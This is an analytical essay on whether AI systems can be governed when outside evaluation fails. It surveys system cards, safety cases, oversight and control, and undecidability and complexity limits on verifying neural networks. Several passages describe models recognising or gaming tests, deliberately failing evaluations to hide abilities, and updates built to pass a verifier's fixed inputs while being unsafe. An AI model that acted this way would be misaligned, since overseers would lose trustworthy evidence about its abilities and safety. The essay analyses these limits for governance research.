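# Can an AI system be governed if its developers cannot evaluate it from outside?

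## What it means to evaluate an AI system from outside

Companies that develop advanced AI models test each new model before they release it. They look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computers, and for signs that the model is misaligned, meaning that it has aims or tendencies its developers did not intend and would reject. An evaluation is any procedure that gathers evidence about what a system can do or tends to do and ends in a verdict. Governing a system means enforcing stated conditions that determine what it may do, or whether anyone may build or use it. Governance therefore depends on evaluation, because nobody can enforce a condition without some way to tell whether a system meets it.

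An AI system becomes hard to evaluate from outside when its work exceeds people's ability to check it. A developer or regulator can then use another AI system to review the work, but the reviewer may share the flaws of the system under review, and it may well come from the same company. People disagree about whether a system can be governed this way.

In 2026 the dispute became practical. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the American company's November announcement of its newest models, lists among its prerelease test results solutions to two open problems in black-hole physics and a formalised proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 30 hours. A computer can check a formalised proof line by line. Work in physics can seldom be checked this way, so somebody has to read it and be able to follow it.

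In October the British government's AI Security Institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress in capability had outpaced several of the practices for managing risk and overseeing frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and that when a model scores well on a company's alignment benchmarks, it is hard to know whether training simply taught it to game them.

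### How a test result becomes a release decision

A developer usually publishes its evaluations in a system card, a long report that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, dated 28 May, is a good example because the release was fairly ordinary. Opus 4.8 improved on Opus 4.7 but remained weaker than Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had already assessed and had not opened to the general public. Stronger models have followed, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, has the same sequence of thresholds, verdicts and safeguards.

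The thresholds come from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for catastrophic risks. Two of the thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one (CB-1) if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons of a known type. The higher one (CB-2) concerns novel weapons. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit.

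Anthropic ran automated tests to place Opus 4.8 against these thresholds. On two long virology tasks, where the company counts an overall score above 0.80 as notable, the model scored 0.77 and 0.89. On a set of virology questions with images, it scored 0.47, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, supplied an exercise built on unpublished data. Participants study a small set of measurements on RNA sequences, predict how other sequences will function, and then design better ones. Dyno had given 57 people the same exercise since 2018. Opus 4.8 scored above their 90th percentile at prediction and below their 75th at design.

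People have to interpret scores like these before making a decision. At Anthropic, subject specialists write up what they think the results mean, colleagues comment, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision. For Opus 4.8, the company assumed that the model had the lower-threshold abilities, so it added classifiers (programs that screen conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones) and restricted who could have them switched off. With those protections in place, it called the remaining risk "very low but not negligible" and released the model.

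For the higher threshold, Anthropic instead relied on its earlier decision that Mythos Preview did not cross it. Opus 4.8 looked no stronger on the tests that mattered most, so the company skipped the expensive part of the work, in which experts probe the model for harmful help and human volunteers attempt tasks with its assistance. That seems sensible, but it means the verdict on Opus 4.8 can be no more reliable than the one on Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests and decided whether the models crossed it. It also reworded the threshold between the two assessments, and describes the change as a clarification that would not have altered its earlier conclusions.

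Misalignment is harder to quantify than capability. Completing a virology task shows that a model can do that task, but behaving well in a thousand test conversations shows only how a model behaves in conversations of that sort. Anthropic judged Opus 4.8 "broadly unconcerning" in this respect. By 1 September, in the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Its stated reason was recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests, rather than results from the scheduled alignment tests.

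Restrictions on AI models depend on these judgements, so if a judgement is wrong, the restrictions based on it will be wrong too. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* declares the company's Astra model the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its own framework. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The finding obliges OpenAI to add stronger safeguards. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names, Fable, which has safeguards and is available to everyone, and Mythos, which is for organisations that pass a vetting process. The law has begun to rely on such assessments too. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* ties the company's risk assessments to California's frontier AI statute and the European Union's AI Act, and in some cases extends them to models that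 only its own staff use.

### Safety cases

A safety case explains why a system's test scores should reassure anyone, which a list of scores alone does not. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, able to withstand challenge, that people can use a system in a particular setting at an acceptable level of risk. The practice comes from older safety-critical industries, and aviation and nuclear power are the usual comparisons. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments consider using such arguments to judge whether companies comply with future regulation.

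Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) largely follows this form. Its argument about misalignment consists of eight numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, which Anthropic supports partly with its own alignment assessment. The company also lists ways the argument could fail, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. This format lets a critic point to the step that looks weak.

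*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from OpenAI, proposes moving the safety argument earlier, to the training stage. Developers would document safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success at tasks. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation.

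Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, thinks the problem OpenAI concedes is much more serious than OpenAI admits. Westover argues that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement without a principled basis while companies pressed them to approve, and dangerous development would continue with the auditors' approval. Westover still wants risk assessment to inform how fast companies proceed, but objects to making it the test for whether they may proceed. That objection has force as long as the case for a model's safety rests on evidence that nobody knows how to interpret.

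### Oversight and control

Laws that call for "human oversight" often blur the difference between detecting an AI system's misbehavior and preventing it. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) separates control from oversight. Control consists of technical and operational measures, in place before or during use, that prevent failures, such as a sealed computing environment or a person who must approve the system's actions. Oversight works through management and policy, or after the event, to detect failures, remedy them, or give people a reason to avoid future ones. Under this scheme, testing a model for weaknesses before release counts as oversight, and it prevents harm only if someone uses a control to act on the findings.

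Control requires either limits that engineers can define in advance or a person who can judge on the spot. A car's fuel injector runs too fast for any human to supervise, but engineers control it well because they know the whole system and the conditions it will meet. Nobody has listed the conditions that a general-purpose AI system will meet. Manheim and Homewood call the ability to detect failures the sine qua non of oversight, and detection requires an overseer who understands the system well enough to recognise a failure. An employee who clicks "approve" without that understanding only makes an automatic process look supervised. Manheim and Homewood accept that for some systems no existing method is enough, and they hold that the developer must show that its methods are adequate for the risk.

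It is not always clear where a system ends. A human inspector at the end of an automated factory line can be described as overseeing the line, or as one part of a system that includes both. Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that safety engineers have to draw this boundary first. If they draw it too narrowly, they miss risks they are responsible for, and if they draw it too widely, they must answer for things they cannot control. This matters for AI because developers increasingly use models to monitor other models. If the monitoring model is inside the boundary, its approval is just another output of the system, and somebody still has to evaluate the system as a whole.

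### Three meanings of "outside"

An evaluator can be outside an AI system in three ways, and people who call for outside evaluation do not always say which they mean. The system may be unable to influence the measurement, the evaluator may be able to judge the output without the system's help, or the evaluator may have no stake in the verdict. A fully outside evaluator meets all three conditions, but any one of them can fail while the others hold.

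A system can undermine an outside evaluation by influencing the measurement. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, by Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, recalls the Volkswagen scandal of 2015. The carmaker's engineers had written software that detected emissions tests and altered the car's performance until the test ended. The American regulator knew how to measure exhaust and had nothing to gain from a clean result, but its readings were worthless because the car behaved differently on the test stand. Gasser and colleagues add that an AI model may come to optimise for test conditions without any engineer telling it to.

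Evaluating an AI system from outside requires the ability to judge its work as well as independence. Suppose a language model rewrites parts of a large, old piece of software, and a reviewer with no tie to the developer reads the changes. The model cannot affect the review. But as Manheim and Homewood point out, even the people who maintain such software often do not understand what a change will do. Automated tests or a formal proof may catch some errors, but an honest reviewer who reads the changes as they arrive cannot tell whether they are safe.

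A developer's own evaluators have a stake in the result. One test of Opus 4.8 asked whether the model could design DNA fragments that evade the screening systems of companies that synthesise DNA. Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven of ten pathogens and Mythos Preview for none. This was a problem for the case for releasing Opus 4.8, which relied on the model being no more dangerous than Mythos Preview. Anthropic examined the discrepancy and concluded that Mythos Preview had chosen a reasonable approach that the automatic grading script wrongly penalised. That is quite plausible, and the company does not use this test to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its staff were competent to investigate, and nothing suggests that the model tampered with the result, but they worked for the company that wanted to release Opus 4.8. Outside testers reduce this problem without always removing it. METR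 (2026), a research group that tests frontier models, assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 without pay, but Anthropic could review and edit the published summary before METR signed off on it.

### The argument that such systems cannot be governed

The worry about AI judges can be stated as an argument with five premises. The reconstruction below combines concerns that different writers raise separately, and few of them would endorse all of it.

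1. To govern a system is to make what it may do depend on whether it meets certain conditions.
2. Someone must therefore be able to tell whether it meets them.
3. Past some level of ability, no human can tell from the system's outputs.
4. The judges that remain are other AI systems, or people who rely on AI systems.
5. Judges of that kind are not independent of what they judge.

The conclusion is that nobody can govern a system past that level of ability.

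The opening premise is close to a definition, and the demand that someone be able to tell applies Manheim and Homewood's point about detection to governance as a whole. The claim about the remaining judges describes something that has already begun. The Opus 4.8 card and the August Risk Report each contain a section headed as Claude's own review of the assessment, although humans still make the decision. A developer uses an AI judge to regain the ability to evaluate work that people cannot follow. According to the last premise, this makes the evaluation less independent, because the judge may have learned from the same data as the system it evaluates, may make the same mistakes, and may even be the same model.

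The argument has two gaps. First, it requires that someone be able to tell, by whatever means, whether a system meets the conditions, but it shows at most that humans cannot tell from the outputs. Evidence might also come from the model's internal activity or from firm limits on what it can reach. Second, it assumes that a judge that is not independent is of no use, but a company's own accountant is not independent of the company and still catches errors. To support its conclusion, the argument must show that AI judges depend so heavily on what they judge that their verdicts carry too little information to act on.

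Four positions respond to the argument, two in support and two against. One supports the premise about human limits by holding that no procedure, human or mechanical, can settle the relevant questions for every possible system. Another supports the same premise with a narrower claim, that evaluators can certify only what they can perceive and so will pass differences they cannot notice. Supporters of step-by-step oversight deny that reliance on AI judges is fatal, since people might use systems they have already checked to help them check slightly stronger ones. Those who would govern without judging each output deny that anyone must be able to tell from a system's outputs whether it is fit to use.

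## The case that no general verifier can exist

Some computer scientists think that nobody can build a procedure that reliably tells safe AI systems from unsafe ones, and that this follows from theorems logicians proved between 1931 and 1953. If they are right, neither cleverer evaluators nor faster computers will make such a procedure possible.

Yampolskiy (2016) named the idea in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, a preprint published in a journal the following year. A verifier here is anything that checks a proof step by step, whether a mathematician, a whole profession or a computer program. A proof can be trusted only as far as its checker. The checker may have made a mistake, so somebody should check the checker, and somebody else should check that person, until nobody is left. The chain usually ends with one person, whose brain nobody knows how to verify. A verifier that checks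 itself does not end the regress, because a fault could make it report that it has none.

Yampolskiy extends this to software and then to AI, which also learns new behaviour and acts in situations its designers never saw. The preprint suggests that capability and control are related like position and momentum in quantum mechanics, so that more of one means less of the other, but it offers no derivation. The regress is a real argument, but it applies to every proof ever checked, so it cannot show that AI is a special case. Yampolskiy also grants that checking for probable correctness should give people as much assurance as they are willing to commit resources to. Later writers turned to the theory of computation for an argument that would be harder to dismiss.

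### Rice's theorem and the halting problem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares the proof to a library catalogue that lists, for every book, whether a sequel will follow. If an author looks up their own book and does the opposite, the catalogue is wrong about that book whichever answer is listed. In the same way, a programmer with a perfect halting predictor could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code, loops forever if the prediction is "stops", and stops if the prediction is "loops".

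Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result in 1953. He proved that if a yes-or-no question about what programs do has the answer "yes" for some programs and "no" for others, no procedure can answer it correctly for all programs. The theorem covers only behaviour, so it applies to whether a program ever does something harmful, but not to whether its text is shorter than a hundred lines, which is easy to check.

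Suppose a developer wants to know whether a program will ever delete its user's files. Take any other program together with its input, call the pair M, and write a small program S that simulates M and deletes the files if M halts. S is then safe if M runs forever and unsafe if M halts. Writing S from the code of M is mechanical, so a procedure that always gave the right verdict on programs like S could also determine, for any M, whether M halts, which Turing proved no procedure can do.

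Watching S run does not solve the problem. If M halts after a trillion steps, S looks harmless for a trillion steps. Observing an unsafe version of S for long enough will reveal that it is unsafe, but no finite period of observation can confirm that a safe version is safe.

### Machines of finite size

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) builds the most elaborate case on these foundations in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, which defines artificial general intelligence as a system that can carry out any computation and rewrite itself without limit. If the inputs to such a system have no maximum length, Rice's theorem applies directly. Trying to prove safety from formal rules does not avoid this problem. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 shows that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without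 a proof, and Gumbau Mezquita argues that some of these will be about an AI system's safety. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, draw on Gödel and Turing to reach a similar conclusion, that sufficiently expressive AI systems will behave in ways nobody can predict.

An obvious objection is that real computers are finite. A machine with a fixed memory has a finite number of states, so it must either stop or return to an earlier state, and an observer who waited long enough could find out which. Gumbau Mezquita accepts this for any one fixed machine, but argues that a certificate for a general system would have to hold on every finite configuration of hardware. The argument uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no procedure can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure.

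The proof represents a computation as a grid in which each row shows the contents of a machine's memory at one moment and the next row shows the moment after. A logical statement can require that the top row contains the input, that each row follows from the one above, and that the machine has stopped in some row. A finite grid satisfies this statement if and only if the machine stops. Certifying that no finite grid satisfies it therefore means certifying that the machine never stops, which is the halting problem.

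This works only because "every finite configuration" includes computers larger than anyone could ever build. If the size is capped, the number of configurations is finite and exhaustive search is possible in principle, though it may be infeasible in practice. Chess on an ordinary board has about 10^44 positions, and a memory of one million bits has 2^1,000,000 possible states. Gumbau Mezquita notes that checking even one fixed structure can be PSPACE-hard, and computer scientists generally believe that such problems take impractically long in the worst case. For physical machines, then, the barrier is the amount of computation required, which, unlike a logical impossibility, depends on how the machine is designed.

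### Systems that rewrite themselves

A verdict on an AI system may no longer hold after the system modifies itself. Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a rule that takes a program and returns its successor, and asks whether the successor has the same status, safe or unsafe, as the original. Under some conditions, chiefly that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, no procedure can answer this for every program. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the preservation of safety status, which is itself a yes-or-no property of a program's behaviour.

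The paper then concludes that no algorithm can take a program already certified as safe and decide whether its next version will be safe. This does not quite follow. In the paper's example, a program has the desired property if it answers every input, and the update rule leaves it able to answer only one. Every program with the property loses it, so the prediction is always "no" and requires no calculation. The conclusion does hold for a less restrictive update rule. Suppose a safe program updates by replacing itself with whatever program its answer to the input zero encodes. Predicting whether the successor is safe then means judging an arbitrary program, which Rice's theorem rules out. The result therefore applies to systems that might turn into anything, and many systems that change are more limited.

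Gumbau Mezquita argues that having a second AI supervise the first, a third supervise the second, and so on never produces an unconditional certificate. If a supervisor looks at only a fixed part of a system's behaviour, it can miss changes in the rest. A supervisor that could follow everything the system might do would have to be as general as the system itself, so the same theorems would apply to it, and nobody would be left to certify the supervisor at the top.

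This is Yampolskiy's regress restated in terms of computability, and the proof needs the extra assumption that every supervisor also rewrites itself without limit. A developer can freeze a supervisor so that it remains the program somebody examined. A supervisor also doesn't always have to be as capable as the system it supervises, since a short program can check a long mathematical proof that a much more capable one discovered. The argument still shows that an AI supervisor's certificate depends on the supervisor being reliable, but the same is true of a human auditor's signature.

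### How hard real networks are to verify

Neural networks are a narrower class than arbitrary programs, and researchers have established how hard several kinds are to verify. The simplest is the feedforward ReLU network, which passes numbers through a series of layers once. Each unit in a layer passes on its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites the standard result, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete. These properties are linear limits on the output across a bounded range of inputs. Anyone can confirm that a given input breaks a limit by running the network on it, but to show that no such input exists, a verifier may have to consider up to 2^n combinations of on and off units in a network with n units. NP-completeness means that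 nobody knows a method that finishes quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe there is none, although many individual cases can still be verified quickly.

Language models use a different design, the transformer, which processes each word by drawing on other words in the text through a mechanism called attention. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified version in which each position attends to exactly one other. It shows that deciding whether such a transformer accepts any text at all is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that in the worst case the memory needed grows exponentially with the size of the transformer. If "accepts" stands for "misbehaves", this is the same as deciding whether any input triggers the misbehaviour. It is equally hard to decide whether two such transformers accept exactly the same texts, which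 is what someone would have to do to prove that an update changed nothing.

The difficulty arises because a small transformer of this type can count to an enormous number. Bergsträßer and colleagues construct a family of them, with size growing modestly with a number n, in which the shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2^n) symbols. For n = 10, that number has more than 300 digits. Every deployed model has a maximum input length far below that, so this particular worst case would never arise in use.

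*The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result for softmax attention, the smooth form that most language models use. No procedure can decide, for every transformer with just two softmax layers, whether it accepts at least one text. Such transformers can count how often each symbol occurs and test whether the counts satisfy a polynomial equation. Some text passes the test exactly when the equation has a solution in whole numbers, and mathematicians have known since 1970 that no general method can decide whether such a solution exists. This result, too, requires texts of unlimited length.

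A developer is more likely to ask whether a model will reveal a secret in response to any prompt up to a certain length. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) analyses this bounded version for a model that always gives the same reply to the same prompt. Confirming a leak only requires running the prompt and checking the reply. Certifying that no prompt within the limit causes a leak is co-NP-complete, which means it is as hard as proving that no input makes a ReLU network violate a given specification. Limiting prompt length therefore removes the logical impossibility, but certification can still require far too much computation.

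The difficulty of verification depends heavily on architecture, though. Feng and Stiller also examine stripped-down attention models with only two possible outputs. If the early layers attend only to short stretches of neighbouring text and a single attention mechanism then averages over the whole text, an algorithm can certify the model in a reasonable time. With two layers that each attend to the whole text, the problem becomes co-NP-complete again.

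They also measured what incomplete checking misses. They planted secrets in language models and recorded the models' responses to all 4,096 prompts for each secret. In 30 combinations of secret and model, at least one prompt produced a leak. An auditor who picked 256 prompts at random would be expected to find no leak in about 41 percent of those combinations. The complete check caught all 30, but it was possible only because the list of prompts was short.

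### Sound, complete and fast

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, combines results of this kind into a three-way trade-off. A verifier is sound if it never approves a misaligned system, complete if it never rejects an aligned one, and tractable if it finishes in time that grows only moderately with the system's size. Agarwal argues that no verifier can be all three for any non-trivial alignment property that must hold on every possible input. The problem is NP-hard for feedforward ReLU networks and undecidable for architectures that can carry out any computation. Agarwal notes that deployed language models do not strictly belong to the second group, because they have fixed input length and limited numerical precision, so the relevant obstacle for them is computational hardness.

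The paper adds a separate argument about evidence. Suppose a classifier takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 whenever the number exceeds a threshold. It counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95 percent of inputs, so its threshold must be no higher than 0.05. A classifier with a threshold of 0.04 is therefore aligned and one with a threshold of 0.06 is not, but they differ only on inputs between those two values, and a tester who tries none of those inputs cannot tell them apart. Agarwal assumes that for more complicated systems, every finite set of tests leaves such indistinguishable pairs.

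The example is weaker than it looks, because a tester who knows the standard can try 0.05 itself, and that one test settles every case except a threshold of exactly 0.05. A tester who can open the classifier can read the threshold directly. Nobody can read the answer off a large network so easily, but the argument about evidence still restricts only verifiers that are limited to feeding in inputs and looking at outputs, not those that reason from the network's internal structure.

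Agarwal's own experiment includes a verifier of this second type. The experiment used a tiny network with two inputs and 32 hidden units, trained to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. The verifier used interval bound propagation, which tracks the whole range of possible values through each layer to calculate a guaranteed minimum output. In one pass, it certified 49 percent of the region, which contains infinitely many inputs. For 64 percent or more, it returned "inconclusive".

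A developer can keep two of the three properties by giving up the third. Exact solvers are sound and complete but may take exponentially long. Interval methods are sound and fast but leave some cases undecided. Tests are fast and easy to apply to any system, but a good score does not rule out misalignment. Agarwal places all current alignment evaluations in this group. OpenAI's statement that GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely than its predecessor to produce disallowed content was accurate for the company's test prompts, but it gave no upper bound on how often the model would produce such content on other prompts.

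### A verdict on one program

Undecidability means that no single method can answer every question in an infinite family. It may still be possible to answer a particular one. For example, a program whose only instruction is to print "hello" clearly won't delete any files. But a single program can also be very hard to judge. If M searches for a counterexample to an unsolved conjecture in mathematics, certifying S means proving the conjecture. However, a developer has no reason to build S instead of something easier to check.

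Melo and colleagues accept Rice's theorem but think people draw the wrong lesson from it. They agree that nobody can verify an arbitrary AI system, but argue that an engineer can start from components with proven properties and combine them in ways that preserve those properties, building an endless variety of systems that are safe by construction. They also require that the system always halt. An ordinary feedforward network does, because it performs a fixed number of operations. If its input is L bits long, there are 2^L possible inputs, so checking them all is possible in principle.

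Since 2^L is usually far too many, Melo and colleagues instead suggest a filter, in which a separate judge function examines each output before release. If the judge rejects an output, the system substitutes a harmless default, so it can never release anything the judge would reject, whatever the network does. The guarantee can fail if the network runs in a loop, as when a language model works as an agent and calls itself repeatedly. The judge approves outputs one at a time, and if the loop never finishes, there may be no final output to judge. A counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps restores the guarantee of halting.

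The weakness of this proposal is the judge function, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge. It is easy to write a judge that blocks commands to delete files, but nobody knows how to write one that recognises bad advice in theoretical physics, and the argument that such systems cannot be governed starts from this kind of output. A system that always halts can in principle be checked for alignment, but it may turn out to be misaligned. Verification tools also lag some way behind the proposal. Engineers can now verify useful properties of modest feedforward networks, and they compare their tools in an annual competition, but Bergsträßer and colleagues point out that transformers remain largely out of reach.

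A developer can also settle for a verifier that sometimes answers "unknown". Rice's theorem allows this, because it only excludes procedures that give a correct yes or no every time. However, *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that any fixed, sound formal verifier will fail to certify some interactions that comply with the policy, because compliant interactions can be more complex than the verifier's rules can handle. How often this happens in practice has to be measured, and it varies widely. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) reports on a certificate concerning how sensitive a system's numerical representation of a text is to small edits. The certificate is valid wherever its premise holds, which was the case for 98 to 100 percent of long paragraphs but only 20 to 30 percent of short adversarial queries. Users know where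 the certificate applies, but it is of limited use because it often doesn't cover the inputs an attacker would choose.

### Changes after certification

Gumbau Mezquita replies to Melo and colleagues that a certificate for one finite machine covers only that machine at that moment. If the system modifies itself, someone has to certify the new version, and a system that keeps running until that is done runs unchecked. Routine retesting does not solve this problem. For any verifier that inspects a finite set of inputs in a predictable way, Gumbau Mezquita constructs a sequence of versions that behave well on exactly those inputs and badly on all others, so every version passes despite being unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita does not suggest that such a sequence is likely to arise by accident.

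This is the best argument on the sceptical side because it concerns something developers do. Companies release models in numbered versions and can test each one, but they also apply verdicts about one model to a later one, as Anthropic did from Mythos Preview to Opus 4.8. Even without a new release, an agent can become a different system by saving notes, installing tools, or writing and running programs, although its underlying model stays the same.

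Gumbau Mezquita lists several remedies. If engineers restrict self-modification to a small set of permitted changes, the theorem about updates may no longer apply. They can make the system wait for approval before a new version runs. They can also require it to supply a formal proof that each action is safe, which a simple program checks, although this blocks safe actions whose proofs are too long. Each remedy makes the system slower or less capable, and Gumbau Mezquita presents these losses as evidence of a deep conflict between safety and generality. A regulator could treat the same remedies as licence conditions, approving a named version, allowing specified kinds of change, and requiring a new assessment for anything else.

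### What governance requires

The program S would fit on half a page and has no intelligence. Rice's theorem applies to simple programs as well as intelligent ones, so if undecidability made governance impossible, ordinary software would already be ungovernable. Aviation authorities approve flight software without a procedure that could judge every possible program. They can do this because engineers write flight software to be checkable, and because the authorities accept a tolerable level of risk instead of requiring certainty.

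Other institutions work in a similar way. Großmann, who is sceptical of alignment as a goal, observes that negligence law judges an action by what was knowable beforehand. Risk analysts use F-N curves, which set a maximum acceptable frequency for accidents of each size. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) uses such a curve to argue that safe, highly capable AI is impossible. Yao reasons that more capable systems can do more damage, so the acceptable error rate must shrink towards zero while verifying safety takes more work. But in its simplest form the curve only requires that an accident ten times as deadly be ten times as rare, so the permitted frequency stays above zero unless the possible harm is infinite.

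A regulator who accepts some risk still has to estimate it. Airlines can calibrate a claimed failure rate against decades of accident records. Agarwal points out that alignment evaluations have no equivalent, because nobody has an independent measure of a system's alignment to compare with its scores. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends treating each safety claim as a conjecture that must survive determined attempts to refute it. A benchmark score of 99.9 percent then matters less than the 0.1 percent of cases that failed. Evaluators can do this without a proof, but they still cannot tell how much risk remains when they stop finding refutations.

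The theorems therefore restrict what a law can sensibly demand. A statute that required proof of safe behaviour on every possible input would rule out every general-purpose model now in use, however safe, because nobody can supply such a proof. Lawmakers could instead require a stated level of confidence for a named version in a described setting without conflicting with any of these results. Whether anyone can honestly reach that level of confidence depends on the quality of the evidence, not on computability theory.

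## The case that an evaluator can certify only what it can perceive

Apart from any limits on computability, evidence about an AI system can be weak because the evaluator is unable to notice what matters. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) builds a theory of evaluation on this point. If two pieces of work look the same to an examiner, the examiner has to give them the same mark. From this, Mahran derives that tests can show that an AI model is able to tell certain things apart, but cannot show that it is unable to, unless the model cooperates.

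The result holds even where the theorems of Turing and Rice pose no obstacle. An evaluator who tests a single fixed model on every input in a short list still faces the limit.

### Inputs that look the same

Mahran describes every agent, whether a person or an AI model, as perceiving an input and then responding to what it perceived. Two inputs belong to the same group if the agent cannot tell them apart. Every input belongs to exactly one group, so the groups form what mathematicians call a partition. Someone with red-green colour blindness puts certain red and green cards in one group, while someone with ordinary colour vision puts them in two.

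Let P(s) be what the agent perceives when it receives the input s. Inputs s and t are in the same group when P(s) = P(t). The agent's response is a function E of what it perceives, so its response to s is E(P(s)). If s and t are in the same group, then E(P(s)) = E(P(t)), and the agent responds to both in the same way. This applies to anything an agent works out from what it perceives, including a verdict, a report about itself or a monitor's alarm.

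Suppose two versions of a long physics derivation differ in one step, which is correct in only one of them. A reviewer who does not notice the difference must accept both or reject both, and will be wrong about one. Reading more carefully helps only if the reviewer then notices the difference.

One agent is at least as sharp as another if it separates every pair of inputs that the other separates. Often each of two agents separates some pairs that the other doesn't, so neither is at least as sharp as the other. Mahran expects this to be the usual case for agents built differently. What counts as the agent also matters. A mathematician working with a proof-checking program can separate valid from invalid formal proofs that would look alike to the mathematician alone, so for Mahran's purposes the two together can be a different evaluator.

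### The echo test

In this theory, a test is a set of inputs and a rule that lists the acceptable replies to each. An evaluator can grade the test if the rule gives the same list for any two inputs that the evaluator cannot tell apart. Otherwise the evaluator would have to apply different standards to inputs that look identical to it, and would sometimes apply the wrong one.

Mahran concentrates on the echo test, in which the evaluator sends an input and the model passes if it returns something the evaluator cannot distinguish from that input. Nobody would choose a model this way, but the test is useful in proofs. Any model sharp enough to pass it is also sharp enough to pass every other test the evaluator can grade, as long as each input has at least one acceptable reply. So no other gradable test can reveal anything about a model's sharpness that the echo test cannot.

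In a small example, the six possible inputs are numbered 1 to 6, and each number can also be a reply.

| Agent | Inputs it groups together |
|---|---|
| Evaluator A | {1,2} {3,4} {5,6} |
| Model B | {1} {2} {3} {4} {5} {6} |
| Model C | {1,2,3,4} {5,6} |
| Evaluator D | {1} {2,3} {4,5} {6} |

Model B can tell all six inputs apart. When A sends 2, B can work out that A sees only "1 or 2" and reply with 1. A cannot tell 1 from 2, so B passes. B can pass on every input by replying only with 1, 3 or 5. A model with the same groups as A could give the same replies, so nobody could tell from a record of the exchange, however long, which of the two models A had tested.

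Mahran calls this emulation from above. If a model can tell apart all the inputs its evaluator can, it can match the replies of any agent whose behaviour depends only on which of the evaluator's coarser groups an input belongs to. The proof follows the example, because the model can always identify the group, ignore its own finer distinctions and reply as that agent would.

Model C has the opposite problem. It cannot distinguish input 2 from input 3, so it must give both the same reply. A accepts 1 or 2 for input 2 but not for input 3, accepts 3 or 4 for input 3 but not for input 2, and rejects 5 and 6 for both. C will therefore fail at least once if A tries both inputs. If A tried only inputs 1 and 2, C could still pass by replying 1 to each.

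The second theorem, detection from below, generalises this. If a model merges two inputs that have no acceptable reply in common, and the evaluator tries both, the model must fail on at least one. The two theorems have opposite implications because an agent can ignore a difference it notices but cannot respond to one it misses.

### A floor without a ceiling

Together the theorems give only a lower bound on a model's sharpness. A model that passes the echo test on every input is at least as sharp as the evaluator, but the test can't show whether it is sharper, because B and a model with A's own groups can both pass with identical replies. Only a sharper evaluator can raise the bound. Better prompts and harder questions don't help as long as B's replies don't depend on its extra distinctions.

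C fails the test because it cannot pass, but B could fail deliberately by giving the same replies. A failure therefore proves that a model lacks a distinction only if the model passes whenever it can, which is what Mahran means by cooperation. A safety case that argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks some ability has to assume that the model was trying. Anthropic's judgement that Mythos Preview does not reach the company's higher threshold for biological weapons depends on this assumption to the extent that it relies on test scores. OpenAI's finding that Astra reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity does not, because a model cannot repeatedly break into well-protected systems unless it has the ability.

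The conclusion predates the theory. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) wrote in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish lower bounds on what a model can do but not upper bounds, because testers may fail to draw out an ability that is there. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. That low score reflected how people were using the model, because when another team gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

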